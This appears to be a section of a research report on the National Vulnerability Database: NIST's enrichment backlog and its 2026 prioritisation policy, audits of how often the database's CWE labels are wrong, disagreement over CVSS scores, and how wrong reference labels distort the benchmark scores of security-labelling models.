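NIST's analysts are contractors, and their contract lapsed. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the lapse to January 2021, when a larger company bought the contractor. Only small businesses could hold the contract, so the contractor couldn't take part in its renewal. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022 but had no new contract until May 2024, and the new team wasn't fully trained until that November. CISA had also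 paid about half of the NVD's funding in the 2023 financial year, nearly $3.8 million, but paid nothing the next year.

NIST announced that it would clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. The backlog was about 13,000 records at the start of June, and the inspectors calculate that NIST needed to process 6,200 a month to meet the target. NIST has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. By the end of 2025, the backlog was over 27,000 records.

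NIST accepted the inspectors' recommendations but disputed parts of their account. Its lawyers replied that its laboratories' budget had fallen by about $20 million, and that the backlog coincided with a surge of vulnerabilities as AI spread. The surge helps to explain why the backlog kept growing, but the lapsed contract is a much better explanation for why enrichment nearly stopped in a single month.

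NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% since 2020. Many of the 42,000 also seem to be older records. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security company VulnCheck estimated that NIST had enriched only about 14,000, or 32%, of the vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers. The rest of the 42,000 were probably records from the backlog, or ones that NIST had already labelled and was analysing again because somebody had changed them.

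### The policy of 15 April 2026

NIST now gives priority to three groups of vulnerabilities:

- those in CISA's KEV catalogue, which NIST aims to enrich within one business day;
- those in software that the US federal government uses;
- those in "critical software", as a 2021 presidential order defines it.

The order's definition covers software that runs with special privileges, has privileged access to networks or computers, controls access to data or industrial equipment, or performs a function critical to trust. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists operating systems and the systems that manage logins among its examples.

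Any other new record still appears in the NVD, but with the status "Not Scheduled". Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, and NIST will do so if it has the resources. NIST also gave this status to every backlogged record that had entered the NVD before 1 March 2026. It may enrich some of these later, using the same three priorities. None of them were KEV entries, because NIST had always prioritized those.

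NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. The Office of Inspector General had recommended this, partly because nearly 80% of the organisations in the CVE Program were already supplying scores by August 2025. A severity test built from new records will therefore mostly use the CNAs' ratings as its answers, whereas CTIBench used the NVD's.

Finally, NIST no longer reanalyses every record that is edited after NIST has enriched it. It now does so only if it knows of an edit that materially affects its data. If a CNA rewrites a description to explain the cause more clearly, NIST's old CWE label might therefore stay in place.

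In *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability*, Jericho (2026) logged the figures on NIST's public dashboard and found 123,755 records with the new "Not Scheduled" status on 15 April but only 46,788 on 7 May. Jericho asked where the other 76,967 had gone. NIST had probably moved them to another status, "Modified After Enrichment". It had announced that it would do this in batches for records it had deferred in 2025, and Jericho's log shows several sudden drops of just under 20,000, which look like those batches. NIST had enriched these records at some point in the past, so the April figure greatly overstates how many had never had a NIST label.

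### More than 100,000 vulnerabilities in a year

The number of new records has since grown faster than forecasters expected. In April, Jerry Gamblin of Cisco predicted 70,135 for all of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

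Much of the growth is recent. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) gives a total of just over 67,000 records for 18 September. Even on the lower November count, about 30,000 more appeared in the following eight weeks, or roughly 16,000 a month. That is more than three times the most NIST has labelled in a month, so NIST could not have gone back to labelling every record even with its backlog cleared.

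AI-assisted discovery is probably the main cause. Cornelißen quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, who attributes most of what the company is seeing to it. This is an informed estimate, because the CVE Program doesn't require records to include how the flaw was found. VulnCheck credits Anthropic's Glasswing, the best-known project of this kind, with 442 CVEs by 9 November, or about 0.5% of the year's total. The rest of the AI-assisted finds come from many other researchers and companies that search code with AI tools.

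Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks vulnerabilities and their exploitation, says another cause is that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. But this has been happening for years, so it seems unlikely to explain why disclosures doubled within one year, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, as counted by Google's threat researchers (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

AI is also changing which flaws people find. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that the same researchers found AI-discovered vulnerabilities more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. Random samples of 2023 and 2026 records would therefore differ even if NIST had labelled every record from both years.

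### Plans for better records

On 12 August 2026 NIST asked the public how it should modernise the NVD and use AI and automation in it. The request had 30 questions and stayed open until 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, one reply by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposes four structural changes to the whole CVE system.

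If NIST starts using language models to label vulnerabilities, it could probably cover far more records. But a test built on those labels would partly measure how often the tested model agrees with NIST's, which might give related models an advantage. Test builders would need to know which labels a person had checked.

CISA published a framework for improving CVE data on 22 September. It divides quality into four areas: how the CVE Program is governed, who takes part, its technical systems, and the content of the records. To assess content, CISA proposes to measure the share of records that meet defined criteria and how often records need correction after publication. Both measures would be useful to anyone who relies on the records as an answer key, but Mascellino notes that CISA set no targets or deadlines. Experts quoted in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026)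 were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released baseline figures. In November, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) described the same framework, which had not yet changed what a record must contain.

CISA has shifted its effort towards flaws that attackers exploit. On 28 September it ended its weekly bulletin of new vulnerabilities, which had been organised around severity scores. CISA (2026) now directs readers to the KEV catalogue and its advisories, in line with a June order for federal agencies to prioritise vulnerabilities by evidence of exploitation and exposure. Congress may also formalise the CVE Program. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on the proposal and on officials' warnings that rigid rules could make the program harder to adapt.

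### Who supplies the CWE labels now

A record marked "Not Scheduled" can still have a CWE label. CNAs, which already labelled most records in 2025, are now the main source of these labels. CISA adds some of the labels they leave out, and NIST adds its own to records in the three priority groups.

The NVD shows labels from all three. According to NIST's *National Vulnerability Database*, it began to display CISA's CWE labels in July 2024. In November 2024 it started taking in data from every CNA and every other authorised contributor, and it names the source beside each item. The older download files lacked CISA's labels at first, so two researchers who downloaded the NVD on the same day in the summer of 2024 could have got different labels for the same vulnerability if only one of them used the older files.

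A record can also have labels from both agencies. The Office of Inspector General found at least 21,000 cases between May 2024 and December 2025 in which NIST and CISA had done the same work on the same vulnerability, such as choosing a CWE or a severity score. If a test builder uses one agency's labels to check the other's, agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources, because both agencies used the same contractor and worked from the same public material.

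The mix of NIST and CNA labels also affects how specific the labels are, because NIST's analysts keep to View-1003 and CNAs don't have to. As CNAs supply a larger share of the labels, a model that had learned to label as NIST does would score lower under exact match, even if it recognised flaws just as well as before.

### How the selection changes a score

The NVD was never fully labelled. Adam and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of its vulnerabilities had no usable CWE. But NIST was trying to label everything then, whereas the gaps now result from a decision about which products matter. A test built from NIST's new labels therefore leans towards exploited flaws, operating systems and software that the US government uses, and is much less likely to include a flaw in an obscure web plug-in.

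An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 1,000 new vulnerabilities are all either memory errors or web flaws, that 200 of them fall into NIST's priority groups, and that every reference label is correct. Memory errors make up 70% of those 200 but 10% of the other 800. Model A names the right CWE for 60% of memory errors and 90% of web flaws, while model B does so for 80% of both.

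| | All 1,000 records | The 200 priority records |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 220 | 140 |
| Web flaws | 780 | 60 |
| Model A's accuracy | 83.4% | 69.0% |
| Model B's accuracy | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Model A loses more than 14 points and falls from first place to second when the test builder switches from all the records to the priority records, even though the models and the quality of the labels stay the same. The real effect is probably smaller for a test that also accepts CNAs' labels, but that sample is also biased, towards products whose CNAs supply a CWE.

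A test builder who knows the true mix of flaws can correct for this by weighting the results. In the example, giving memory errors a weight of 22% and web flaws 78% brings model A back to 83.4%. This works only because model A does equally well on memory errors in both groups, which may not hold for real models. The true mix is also unknown if most records have no label. A safer method is to draw a few hundred records at random from everything published, including those marked "Not Scheduled", and pay experts to label them.

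The bias began before April 2026. As the backlog grew, NIST gave priority to vulnerabilities that attracted public attention, affected widely used products or appeared in the KEV catalogue. Alam and colleagues drew CTIBench's questions from 2024 records that had a CWE label in the NVD, and enrichment nearly stopped that year. Their sample may therefore over-represent records from January and early February, or those that NIST prioritised. Scores on it aren't strictly comparable with scores on a set drawn from 2023, and a set drawn after April 2026 will differ from both.

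Filtering on status can pick up the wrong records, because the names in NIST's download service differ from those on its website. NIST's *Vulnerability Status* says that "Enriched" on the website is "Analyzed" in the download, and "Not Scheduled" is "Deferred". A script that keeps only "Analyzed" records gets NIST's selection but drops the tens of thousands of older records that NIST moved to "Modified" in the spring. The meaning of "Deferred" has also changed. In March 2026 it mostly marked old records that NIST had once enriched, but by June it mostly marked records that NIST had never enriched, so a filter on "Deferred" would have returned very different sets of vulnerabilities in those two months.

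## 2021 to 2026: how often the database labels are wrong

Estimates of the share of bad CWE labels in the NVD range from under 3% to 55%, mostly because researchers have counted different things as bad. Some count missing labels, some count labels that break MITRE's current rules, and some count only labels that name the wrong flaw. Labels that name the wrong flaw do the most damage to a test, and they are also the hardest to count because somebody has to find out what the flaw really was.

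### Checks that need no code

The easiest check is to look for inconsistencies inside the database. *Cleaning the NVD* (Anwar, Abusnaina and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2021) studied a May 2018 copy with about 107,200 CVE records. Roughly a third had no specific CWE, only an empty field or a placeholder such as "NVD-CWE-Other". Some of these records gave the specific CWE elsewhere in their text. For example, the CWE field of CVE-2007-0838 held a placeholder, but an evaluator's comment in the same record listed CWE-835, an infinite loop. By searching the text for CWE numbers, the researchers could correct 2,456 records, mostly by replacing a placeholder.

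This improved the database but didn't test its accuracy, because Anwar and colleagues assumed that the NVD's information was correct. They also trained models to infer the CWE from the description. The best model was right 65.6% of the time, which they considered too unreliable to use.

In *Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities*, Alfasi, Shapira and Bremler Barr (2024) found that the NVD and the Linux company Red Hat gave different CWEs to 44.3% of the vulnerabilities that both had labelled. Two labels can differ without conflicting. In the paper's example, CVE-2023-38545, a heap overflow in the download tool curl, the NVD lists CWE-787 (Out-of-bounds Write) and Red Hat lists its broader parent, CWE-119. Alfasi and colleagues don't report how many of the differences are of this kind. Red Hat also considers only its own products, which can lead it to a different label. Exact-match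 scoring counts every difference as an error, so a model that reproduced Red Hat's labels perfectly would score about 56% on a test made from the NVD's labels for the same records.

NIST is more forgiving when it compares its own labels with a CNA's. NIST's *CWE Statistics for CyberDanube as of 10/09/2025* (2025) counts 17 of that security company's 18 labels as matching, just short of the 95% needed for NIST's top grade. Two of the matches are records that CyberDanube labelled CWE-78 and NIST labelled CWE-77, the parent of CWE-78. NIST's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026) counts CWE-121 (stack-based buffer overflow) as a match where NIST has CWE-787, but not CWE-79 (cross-site scripting) where NIST has CWE-89 (SQL injection). A benchmark that scores models by exact match is therefore stricter than NIST is with CNAs.

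*Fixing Invalid CVE-CWE Mappings in Threat Databases* (Şimşek, Xia and colleagues, 2025) checked the NVD against MITRE's mapping permissions. In December 2024, 55% of the NVD's more than 280,000 records had a PROHIBITED or DISCOURAGED CWE or only a placeholder. More than a quarter of all records had only a placeholder, and many of the other labels were standard practice when NIST's analysts chose them. Among records submitted since 2019, only 5% had a DISCOURAGED CWE. The 55% is a good measure of how much of the database is useless for testing precise labels, but not of how often analysts misread a flaw.

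Şimşek and colleagues also wrote a program, FixV2W, that suggests replacements for these labels. It learns from the links between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and products in a 2021 copy of the NVD. They tested it on labels that the NVD had corrected by December 2024. For 65% of the PROHIBITED labels, the program's first ten suggestions included the NVD's new choice. The test counts any label MITRE permits as correct, so it would miss a permitted label for the wrong flaw.

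Someone has to read the records to catch those. Haddad, Aaraj and colleagues did so for 4,012 records in *Automated Mapping of CVE Vulnerability Records to MITRE CWE Weaknesses* (2023), and left about 77% of the NVD's labels as they were. Some of the other changes only add that one weakness led to another, so the remaining 23% isn't an error rate. Some of the corrections also look worse than the originals. CVE-2021-30129 lets an attacker make a file-transfer server run out of memory, and the NVD had filed it under CWE-772, for failing to release a resource. Haddad and colleagues changed this to CWE-787, for writing past the end of a buffer, which is a different flaw from running out of memory. They may have done so because the description contains the word "overflow".

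### How CWEAgent audits a label

Nong and colleagues, in their audit of August 2026, compared the NVD's labels with the code. They did this with language models, because reading thousands of fixes by hand would take too long. Their tool, CWEAgent, works as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrites each of the 842 CWE entries that MITRE allows as labels into a form with eight fields. Among other things, these cover the root cause, what triggers the flaw, which security rule it breaks, and which neighbouring weaknesses people confuse with it. The model also groups the entries by similarity, once for each field. All this happens before the tool looks at any vulnerability.
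2. For each CVE record, GPT-5.4-mini collects the advisory, the patch and the relevant source code, and fills in the same form for the vulnerability. It can also run the static analyser CodeQL.
3. The same model uses the groups to cut the 842 entries to a short list, then scores each remaining candidate separately from 0 to 100. Its instructions are to score the root cause rather than the consequence, and to prefer the most specific entry that fits.
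4. If the result is uncertain, the model asks for particular evidence, such as whether the patch changes the size of a memory allocation or only a bounds check. It can go through steps 2 and 3 up to three times.
5. If the chosen CWE differs from the NVD's, a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judges the disagreement.

A classifier trained on the NVD's labels would learn the NVD's mistakes too, so it couldn't be used to audit those labels. Nong and colleagues therefore took all the tool's CWE information from MITRE's definitions. They also gave it CVE records from before anyone had added a CWE, and archived copies of web pages where they could find them. But the language models inside the tool were very probably trained on many labelled CVE records, so the tool isn't fully independent of existing labels.

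Step 5 matters because a mismatch between the tool's label and the NVD's can have several causes. The labels may overlap, for example because one is broader, or they may describe the same flaw from different but defensible points of view. The evidence may also contradict the NVD's label, or the tool may be wrong.

The researchers tested the two parts of the tool separately. For the first test, two of them chose 100 CVE records whose NVD label they agreed was clearly right. CWEAgent picked the same CWE for 85 of these and a defensible one for another seven. With a single prompt and no tools for finding more evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 got 74 exactly right and GPT-5.4-mini got 46. The procedure therefore adds a lot to the small model it uses. The test left out records with doubtful labels, so it was easier than the database as a whole.

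The second test checked the judging model on 100 cases. In 50 of them, the NVD had later changed its label, and the researchers had confirmed that the old one was wrong. In the other 50, they had confirmed that the NVD's label was right. The model gave the correct verdict in 90 cases. It identified 42 of the 50 wrong labels and flagged one of the correct labels as wrong.

### The results for 15,556 vulnerabilities

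Nong and colleagues then ran CWEAgent on 15,556 open-source vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2026 that have a public fix on GitHub.

| Outcome | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The NVD and the tool chose the same CWE | 7,732 | 49.70% |
| The two CWEs overlap | 3,890 | 25.01% |
| The two differ, but both are defensible | 990 | 6.36% |
| The evidence contradicts the NVD's label | 564 | 3.63% |
| The NVD was right and the tool was wrong | 2,380 | 15.30% |

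The NVD's label is correct for the records in the first and last rows, which together come to 65%, so the 49.70% doesn't mean that half of the NVD's labels are imprecise. Another 31.37% (the second and third rows) have a defensible label that differs from the one CWEAgent assigned. Some mismatches were inevitable because CWEAgent never assigns entries that MITRE discourages or prohibits.

Results varied greatly by weakness:

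| The NVD's label | Records | Same CWE | Contradicted by evidence | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-79, Cross-site Scripting | 2,506 | 89.1% | 1.5% | 5.1% |
| CWE-89, SQL Injection | 441 | 83.9% | 2.9% | 7.0% |
| CWE-125, Out-of-bounds Read | 635 | 77.6% | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| CWE-787, Out-of-bounds Write | 344 | 47.1% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| CWE-122, Heap-based Buffer Overflow | 201 | 44.3% | 11.9% | 8.0% |
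| CWE-863, Incorrect Authorization | 250 | 26.4% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| CWE-20, Improper Input Validation | 461 | 0% | 2.6% | 30.8% |

CWEAgent and the NVD agreed most often on web flaws with well-known names. Among the 20 most common CWEs, heap overflows had by far the most contradicted labels. The low agreement on authorization flaws is evidence against CWEAgent rather than the NVD, since the tool was wrong about four times in ten. For these flaws, a dataset labeled by CWEAgent would be worse than one with the NVD's labels.

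The share of identical labels also varied widely with the organisation that assigned the CVE number (the CNA). Among the 15 CNAs with the most records in the audit, it ran from 39% for Red Hat to 84% for Wordfence, a company that specialises in WordPress. GitHub and MITRE, the two largest, had 46% and 49%. Nong and colleagues recommend considering the CNA when deciding how far to trust a label. They attribute similar gaps between programming languages to the mix of flaws in each, and differences in the mix of flaws may also explain many of the gaps between CNAs. For example, Wordfence probably handles a lot of cross-site scripting, which is easy to label.

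Severity made almost no difference, with the evidence contradicting between 3.1% and 3.8% of labels in each of the four severity bands. Critical flaws had no better labels than medium ones. Exploitation didn't seem to matter either, as the rate was 3.7% for the 241 vulnerabilities with a published attack in the Exploit-DB archive. Only 39 were in CISA's KEV catalogue, too few to say much. A test builder therefore can't get a more accurate answer key by keeping only the most serious vulnerabilities.

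Nong and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that labels have got worse over time. The share of contradicted labels was 1.0% in 2017 and 2.5% in 2018, rose to 6.1% in 2019, and has been between 2.9% and 4.8% since. They note that over 40% of all contradicted labels are from 2024 to 2026, but so are 42% of the records.

### Six kinds of mistake

Two of the researchers then read the evidence for all 564 contradicted labels, starting with the fix, and confirmed that 434 were wrong. They reported these to the NVD, which acknowledged the report. Most of the mistakes fall into six patterns:

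| Pattern | Share | Example | The NVD's label | Better label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence instead of cause | 23.1% | CVE-2026-26014: encryption software can reuse a number that must be unique | CWE-200, Exposure of Sensitive Information | CWE-323, reuse of such a number |
| Wrong sibling | 21.3% | CVE-2022-1160: a text editor reads past the end of a buffer | CWE-787, Out-of-bounds Write | CWE-125, Out-of-bounds Read |
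| Wrong target of an injection | 19.5% | CVE-2026-28211: a program runs text from a log file as Python code | CWE-943, injection into a data query | CWE-95, Eval Injection |
| Wrong kind of access failure | 15.3% | CVE-2024-25618: an outside login can attach to someone else's account through a shared email address | CWE-306, Missing Authentication | CWE-287, Improper Authentication |
| Vague entry on the wrong branch | 10.3% | CVE-2023-0565: a program accepts an unknown language setting | CWE-840, Business Logic Errors | CWE-1287, which covers input of the wrong type |
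| Unsupported extra label | 7.8% | CVE-2024-25639: an AI model's answer can put a script into a web page | CWE-77, CWE-79 and CWE-80 | CWE-79 and CWE-80 |

The database label for CVE-2022-1160 looks reasonable but is wrong. The flaw is in Vim, a text editor written in C, where a zero byte marks the end of a string. Vim copied a line into heap memory without adding the zero byte, then called `strlen`, which counts characters until it reaches a zero byte, so it read past the end of the buffer. A memory-checking tool reported a "heap-buffer-overflow" and, on the next line, a "READ of size 1". The fix adds the missing zero byte. Nothing in this evidence shows a write outside the buffer, so the correct label is CWE-125 (out-of-bounds read).

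The CVE description mentions only a "heap buffer overflow" and doesn't indicate whether the program was reading or writing. An analyst working from View-1003 would have labeled it CWE-787. The memory checker uses the same phrase for reads and writes, which may also be why so many CWE-122 labels are wrong. On a test built from this record, a model that studied the patch and answered CWE-125 would fail, while one that guessed CWE-787 from the description would pass. Accepting a parent or child of the reference label wouldn't help, because CWE-125 and CWE-787 are siblings.

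There is no quick way to repair such labels in bulk, because the 434 mistakes involve 384 different pairs of wrong and right labels, nearly all of which occur only once. In about 80% of the mistakes, the right label belongs to a different family of weaknesses from the wrong one.

### Is the true figure 2.8%?

The 434 confirmed mistakes make up 2.8% of the 15,556 records. For this set of vulnerabilities, that figure is probably too low.

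The judging model missed eight of the 50 wrong labels in its own test. If it missed the same share in the full audit, there would be about 520 wrong labels, or 3.3%. Its instructions were also lenient. When the tool's answer has clear support, the model is supposed to accept the disagreement before considering whether the NVD's label is wrong. One of the prompt's examples of a defensible difference is a label that names the impact instead of the cause. That is the most common kind of mistake among the 434 wrong labels, and MITRE's guidance on root-cause mapping rules it out. The model accepted at least seven of the eight missed labels as acceptable differences.

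The audit would miss mistakes that the NVD and the tool share. For example, a misleading advisory could lead an analyst and a language model to the same wrong CWE, which the audit would count as an exact match. The full manual review covered only the 564 flagged labels, so nobody knows how common this is. Reviewing a random sample of the 7,732 exact matches would give a rough estimate.

The audit also covers only open-source software with a public fix, where the evidence is unusually good. Analysts who label a flaw in a closed product often have only a short advisory to work from, so they probably make more mistakes, and outsiders would find those mistakes much harder to prove.

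### Using models to correct the answer key

Mosievskiy relabelled far more records than Nong and colleagues, but with much less evidence for each. To get training data for a small classifier, Mosievskiy had Claude Sonnet 4.6 assign one of 205 CWEs to each of 318,979 CVE descriptions, for about $395 in total. The NVD already had labels for 244,866 of these records. Sonnet's label was the same as the NVD's for 73.1% of them, and the same or a direct parent or child for 84.5%.

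Mosievskiy then reviewed 100 of the disagreements. Sonnet's label was clearly more accurate in 72, the NVD's was clearly more accurate in 3, both were acceptable in 16, and 9 were ambiguous. If the sample is typical, about 19% of the NVD's labels are worse than Sonnet's, which is seven times the share that Nong and colleagues confirmed as wrong. Most of the gap is probably because Mosievskiy counted a more specific label as more accurate, and the records include many old ones with catch-all labels such as CWE-119.

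The review is weak evidence. Mosievskiy did it alone and, according to the paper, is not a specialist. The review also wasn't blind, because Mosievskiy could see which label was Sonnet's and read Sonnet's reasoning for it, but had no reasoning to read for the NVD's label. Sonnet had seen only the descriptions, so it could not have corrected a label like the one on CVE-2022-1160, where the description omits the fact that determines the right label.

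Letting models correct the labels used to grade models is also somewhat circular. Suppose a language model revises a 1,000-question test, fixing 100 wrong answers but adding 40 mistakes of its own. A new model from the same company might share 30 of those mistakes, while a model from another company that is equally good at recognising flaws shares ten. The first would then score two percentage points higher. On CTIBench, two points is about the gap between GPT-5 and the top model on the January 2026 leaderboard.

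Keeping only the records on which a model and the NVD agree, as Mosievskiy did for the classifier's test set, removes many wrong labels but also the hard cases. Some wrong labels can also remain, because two labellers relying on the same vague sentence can agree on the wrong answer. Nong and colleagues reduced this problem by having one company's model choose the CWE and another's judge it. The separation is only partial, because a Claude model wrote the descriptions of the CWE entries that GPT-5.4-mini matched against.

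It is better for models to find suspect labels and for people to look at the fix and decide. Even a careful tool's flags need checking, since 130 of CWEAgent's 564 were wrong. People should also check some of the labels that no model has flagged. Nong and colleagues timed three people with security knowledge, who took a median of 4.2 minutes per record when given the description, advisory, patch and code. At that rate, one person could label a 1,000-question test in about 70 hours, which is feasible for most research groups. The suppliers who wrote the records can also help. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) describes sharing the data for that year's ranking with CNAs so that they could review it.

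### Disagreement over severity

A fix often shows which weakness a program had, but it is less useful for rating severity under CVSS, which also depends on how an attack would unfold. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate four vulnerabilities each. They focused on ratings that experienced users find difficult, so the participants probably disagreed more than CVSS users usually do.

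Two of the flaws came from the worked examples of FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS. The first was in the Chrome browser, and its official rating is "network", meaning that an attacker can exploit it over a network. About 70% of the participants chose this rating, while the others thought the attack was local. The second was in Adobe Acrobat, and an attacker can exploit it with a malicious PDF file. Its official rating is "local" because the flaw is in the program that opens the file, but about 40% chose "network". One participant pointed out that the PDF comes from the network.

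Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them gave severity ratings that differed from their own earlier ones. Although 85% of users said the system is inconsistent, 80% still find it useful.

Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared the NVD's ratings with those of the CNAs. Of 43,997 vulnerabilities both had scored, 26,931 (61%) had conflicting scores. They identified eight causes from talks with the NVD, six CNAs and other experts. These include mistakes, vague descriptions, ambiguity in CVSS, and details the CNA knows but the NVD doesn't. When important details are missing, the NVD's analysts may assume the worst case.

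Sometimes both ratings are right. CVE-2019-5736 is a flaw in runC, a program that starts containers (isolated environments for running software). Some versions of Linux have default protections that make such flaws harder to exploit, so their suppliers can reasonably give a lower score. Zhang and colleagues also asked two analysts who had exploited the flaw on Ubuntu, Canonical's version of Linux, to rate it. Everyone agreed on six of the eight ratings. The table shows the other two, with the score that the CVSS formula gives.

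| Source | Attack complexity | Privileges required | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVD and Canonical | Low | None | 8.6 |
| Red Hat | High | None | 7.7 |
| SUSE | High | Low | 7.5 |
| The two analysts | Low | High | 7.7 |

The analysts had the best evidence, and their ratings match none of the published ones. They had found that an attacker first needs full control inside the container. Red Hat reached the same score but disagreed with them on both ratings.

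Sometimes the description doesn't contain enough information to determine the rating. Microsoft often uses the same wording for different flaws, and Zhang and colleagues found 291 groups of Microsoft records with identical descriptions. In 207 of them, Microsoft had rated the vulnerabilities differently. Requiring the records in a group to share a CWE and product as well eliminated many of the differences, but 75 of the 159 remaining groups still had different ratings. A model that is given only the description can get every record in such a group right only by luck or memorization.

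Disagreement between CNAs and the NVD seems to have fallen since January 2025. Before then, 48% of CNAs typically differed from the NVD on at least one of the eight ratings, compared with 16% afterwards. However, this comparison counts a vulnerability as agreed if only the CNA has scored it. If the NVD scored a smaller share of new records during its backlog, the figure would have fallen even if the two disagreed just as often on the records they both scored.

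A model can also learn one organisation's rating habits. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt CVSS-BERT, a model that predicts CVSS ratings from a vulnerability's description, and tested it separately on each CNA's records. On Wordfence's records, its accuracy at predicting whether an attack requires a user to act was about 40% lower than its developers had reported. The researchers also read 100 papers that mention CVSS, all from leading security and software engineering conferences. They judged that the results of 25 could change substantially if the ratings came from a different source. Seven of those 25 had used the ratings as the correct answers.

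## What imperfect reference labels do to a model's score

A wrong reference label usually takes a point away from a model, but it can also give a point to a model that makes the same mistake as the person who labelled the record. The effect of wrong labels on a score therefore depends both on how many there are and on how often the model makes the same mistakes as the labellers.

### From wrong labels to a wrong score

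Suppose that a share e of a test's reference labels is wrong, and that a model is truly right on a share a of the items, whatever the quality of their labels. On an item with a sound label, the model gets a point for being right. On an item with a wrong label, a right answer gets nothing, and a wrong answer gets a point only if it happens to match the label. If p is the probability of such a match, then:

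measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)ep

If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, a perfect model scores 1 − e, so with 10% of the labels wrong it would score 90%. On the same labels, a model that is correct 80% of the time, and whose mistakes on mislabeled items match the wrong label one time in five, would score 72.4%. Of that, 72 points come from correct answers on correctly labeled items and 0.4 from wrong answers that match wrong labels.

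If two models have the same p, wrong labels shrink the gap between them but don't change their order. With the numbers above, a true lead of five points becomes a measured lead of 4.4. Anyone who only wants to know which model is better can therefore tolerate a fair number of random errors in the answer key.

Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, proved a version of this. If every item is equally likely to have a wrong label, and every wrong label is equally likely, measured accuracy is a linear function of true accuracy. Their equation is the one above with p = 1/(c − 1), where c is the number of possible labels. For the 956 weaknesses in CWE 5.0, p would be about 0.1%. They also proved that no other pattern of errors guarantees, for every set of models and data, that the model with the highest measured accuracy also has the highest true accuracy.

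### How a worse model can win

In a constructed example, a test has 1,000 items, of which 150 have wrong labels. Model A is right on 95% of the items, at the same rate whether the label is correct or wrong, and its mistakes never match a wrong label. Model B is right on 88% of the correctly labelled items and gives the wrong label as its answer on 60% of the mislabelled ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
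|---|---|---|
| Points on the 850 sound items | About 808 | 748 |
| Points on the 150 wrongly labelled items | 0 | 90 |
| Measured accuracy | About 81% | About 84% |
| True accuracy | 95% | At most 80.8% |

B's true accuracy can't exceed 80.8% because it could be right on at most 60 of the wrongly labelled items.

B wins because it makes most of its mistakes on the items where the labels are wrong. A high p alone would not have been enough. If B were right on 88% of the correctly labelled items and 88% of the wrongly labelled ones, it would score only 76.6%, even if every mistake it made on a wrongly labelled item matched the label. B's mistakes can be concentrated on the wrongly labelled items when a misleading description leads the analyst and the model to the same error, or when the model has learned the analyst's habits.

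The example also requires more than about 10% of the labels to be wrong before B overtakes A. Nong and colleagues confirmed wrong labels in the NVD at a rate of 2.8%. At that rate, a model that repeats 60% of the wrong labels can make up a deficit of only about 1.7 points on the correctly labeled items. A gain of that size could still change the order of leading models on CTIBench, where GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were 0.2 points apart in January 2026.

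### Are real errors random enough?

The error rate in the NVD varies with the type of vulnerability and the project. Nong and colleagues found errors far more often in heap-overflow labels than in cross-site scripting ones. They also found that the evidence contradicted 15.5% of the labels (11 of 71) for radare2, a toolkit for analysing programs, but none of the 89 for phpMyFAQ, a program for running help pages.

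The mistakes they confirmed are so varied that a model has no short list of errors to learn, which supports the defence. But a model can repeat a mistake without having learned it. For example, the vague description of CVE-2022-1160, the flaw in the text editor Vim, could lead any model to the NVD's wrong label.

Research on other kinds of tests suggests that model rankings change little when label errors are rare. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. Correcting the errors in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, hardly changed the ranking of 34 models.

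The models ranked very differently on the mislabelled photographs alone. NASNet, a large model, came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Some reversal is inevitable, since an answer that matches a wrong label can't also match the right one. But the result does mean the larger models had repeated more of the dataset's systematic mistakes. These photographs made up only 2.9% of the test, too few to affect the overall order. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if such photographs made up about 9%, ResNet-18 would be more accurate than the larger ResNet-50 by the corrected labels, but ResNet-50 would still score higher by the original ones.

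Toner and Storkey's experiments are also partly reassuring. They used flawed labels to decide when to stop training a neural network, and in 93% of their settings this worked about as well as using clean labels. Six of their ten datasets had uneven errors. With decision trees, a simpler kind of model, the method failed badly in a test where 42% of labels were wrong. The true accuracy of the tree with the best measured accuracy was 18% lower than that of the best tree available. All these comparisons were between versions of one model, which probably behave more alike than models from different companies.

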